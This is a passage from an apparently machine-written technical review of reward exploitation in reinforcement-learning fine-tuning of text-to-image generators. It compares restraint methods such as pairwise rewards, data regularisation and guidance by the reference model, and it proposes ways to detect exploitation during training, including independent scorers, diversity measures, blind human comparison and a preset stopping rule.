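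Random changes during training are a separate problem. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* reduces them by generating two similar images from the same starting noise and moving the generator towards the one with the higher score. With a reward that combined PickScore and a multimodal judge, the method reached a target score 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO and never produced Flow-GRPO's grid patterns. But for the same gain in reward, it lost about as much diversity as Flow-GRPO. Reducing noise in the updates therefore seems to prevent random damage but not the loss of diversity caused by pursuing the reward.

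### Comparing outputs with each other or with real images

Pref-GRPO compares every pair of images in a group (276 pairs for a group of 24) and replaces each image's score with the share of the other images it beats. This is meant to stop GRPO from magnifying tiny score differences. He et al. agree that pairwise comparison gives a more robust reward, but note that it takes a lot of computation and works only with preference-based scorers.

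The benefit of pairwise comparison has to come from a better judge that evaluates both images together. Using CLIP's scores to decide the pairs would not help. In the earlier group of four images, whose scores ranged from 0.281 to 0.292, the win shares would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The best image's advantage would be 1.34, almost the same as the original 1.36.

Data-regularised reinforcement learning (DDRL) uses real images to restrain the generator. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the penalty is

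$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\Vert\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\left[\log p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)-\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the training data. Only the second term depends on the generator, so the penalty amounts to continued training on that data, similar to what Zhang and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues list industrial-scale validation as its main result, and say that it keeps the generator from forgetting parts of the data.

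The DDRL penalty is better at preserving variety than at preventing rare exploits. Suppose a generator matches the data exactly, except that 10% of its outputs are fooling images that the reference model produced once in $10^{12}$ draws. The DDRL penalty is only $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11, while the usual KL divergence from the reference model is about 2.4. If the generator instead stops producing half of the images in the data, the usual divergence is only 0.69, but the DDRL penalty is infinite.

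The adversarial reward in *The Image as Its Own Reward* also uses real images, but it can adapt during training. If a grid pattern becomes common in the generated images, the scorer can learn to give those images lower scores, while a fixed CLIP score would keep rewarding the pattern as long as it raised the similarity. A scorer that takes only the image as input would still need a separate check that the image fits the prompt.

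No test found so far combines pairwise wins, DDRL or an adversarial reward with raw CLIP.

### Guiding the tuned generator with the original one

Jena and colleagues leave training unchanged and restrain the generator when it is in use. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, mixes the predictions of the reference model and the tuned generator at each denoising step:

$$\gamma_t f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,q)+(1-\gamma_t)f_\theta(x_t,q)$$

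The weight $\gamma_t$ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so the reference model largely sets the layout and the tuned generator adds the detail. A developer can adjust the balance without retraining, but has to run both models for much of the process.

Jena and colleagues tested this on two generators tuned on PickScore or HPSv2, not on raw CLIP. In more than 1,500 votes, 36 people judged the images more varied and better in quality than those from the tuned generators alone, and no worse at matching the prompt.

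The method assumes that any layout the reference model produces can lead to a good image. Jena and colleagues consider this reasonable for changes in style, but less so for changes in the number or position of objects. With a raw CLIP reward, the method could restore variety in layout but would do little about an unwanted texture, because the tuned generator controls the final steps.

### How to detect exploitation during training

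A fall in the training reward indicates a different problem from exploitation. When Deng and colleagues used DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, training was unstable. The HPSv2 score on the training prompts fell from 0.269 to 0.246, and some images turned into noise. Exploitation instead raises the reward, which looks like success, so detecting it requires measurements independent of the reward.

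#### Scorers of a different kind

For a generator trained with CLIP as its reward, useful checks include an object detector, a program that reads text in images, and a multimodal judge that answers separate questions about each part of the prompt. These can catch wrong counts, unrequested words and missing relations between objects, which the CLIP score may not reflect.

A second CLIP-based scorer, such as PickScore or HPSv2, is weaker evidence because it may make the same errors. Even separately trained models can share a weakness. For example, BLIP and SigLIP gave high scores to pictures made to fool CLIP.

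A second scorer helps less if it has the same weaknesses as CLIP. Suppose, for illustration, that a suspicious image is equally likely to be good or an exploit, and that the second scorer accepts 90% of good images. If it also accepts 20% of exploits, an accepted image has an 82% chance of being good. If it shares most of CLIP's weaknesses and accepts 80% of exploits, that chance is only 53%.

Plain CLIP can also miss damage caused by other rewards. In the GARDO table, training without a penalty raised CLIPScore slightly while HPSv3 fell by 31% and diversity by 29%. But a fall in a related scorer is a useful warning. When Jena and colleagues trained on PickScore or HPSv2 without a restraint, the CLIP score fell below that of the untuned generator.

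#### Diversity and human checks

In *GRPO-Guard*, ordinary training on PickScore raised all three outside quality scores, but the generator produced nearly identical faces from different starting noise and distorted people's bodies. A reviewer would notice the repeated faces only by comparing several images for the same prompt.

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* found that diversity fell under all three of its rewards, fastest with PickScore and slowest with a multimodal judge. A diversity score needs a quality check, because badly broken images can also differ from each other. The score should also distinguish lost variety from a change in style. Jena and colleagues do this by comparing how widely the images spread in an image encoder's space, regardless of any shift in their average.

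People can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. They should compare images from the tuned and untuned generators without knowing which is which, and judge how well each image matches its prompt separately from how attractive it is. Small samples can only show large differences, because even if the two generators are equally good, the tuned one will win between 40 and 60 of 100 comparisons about 96% of the time. People should also look at several saved versions of the generator, because the grid patterns that appeared under Flow-GRPO faded and returned.

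#### A stopping rule

A developer can set the stopping rule before training. In one version, the developer picks a few hundred prompts that are not in the training set and generates several images for each at regular intervals during training, reusing the same starting noise each time. Scoring images from the untuned generator with different starting noise shows how much each measure varies by chance.

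Training stops if an independent measure of prompt matching or image quality falls clearly below its best value at two checks in a row, or if diversity drops below a preset limit. If an obvious new fault appears, a person should check it straight away. Once training stops, the developer goes back to the best saved version.

The final test needs new prompts and a measure that played no part in choosing the version of the model to keep, because picking the highest of many results favours lucky ones. *GRPO-Guard* partly follows this practice. It tracked PickScore during the GenEval and text runs and reported three other scores at the end, but one of them was HPSv2, which, like PickScore, comes from CLIP.
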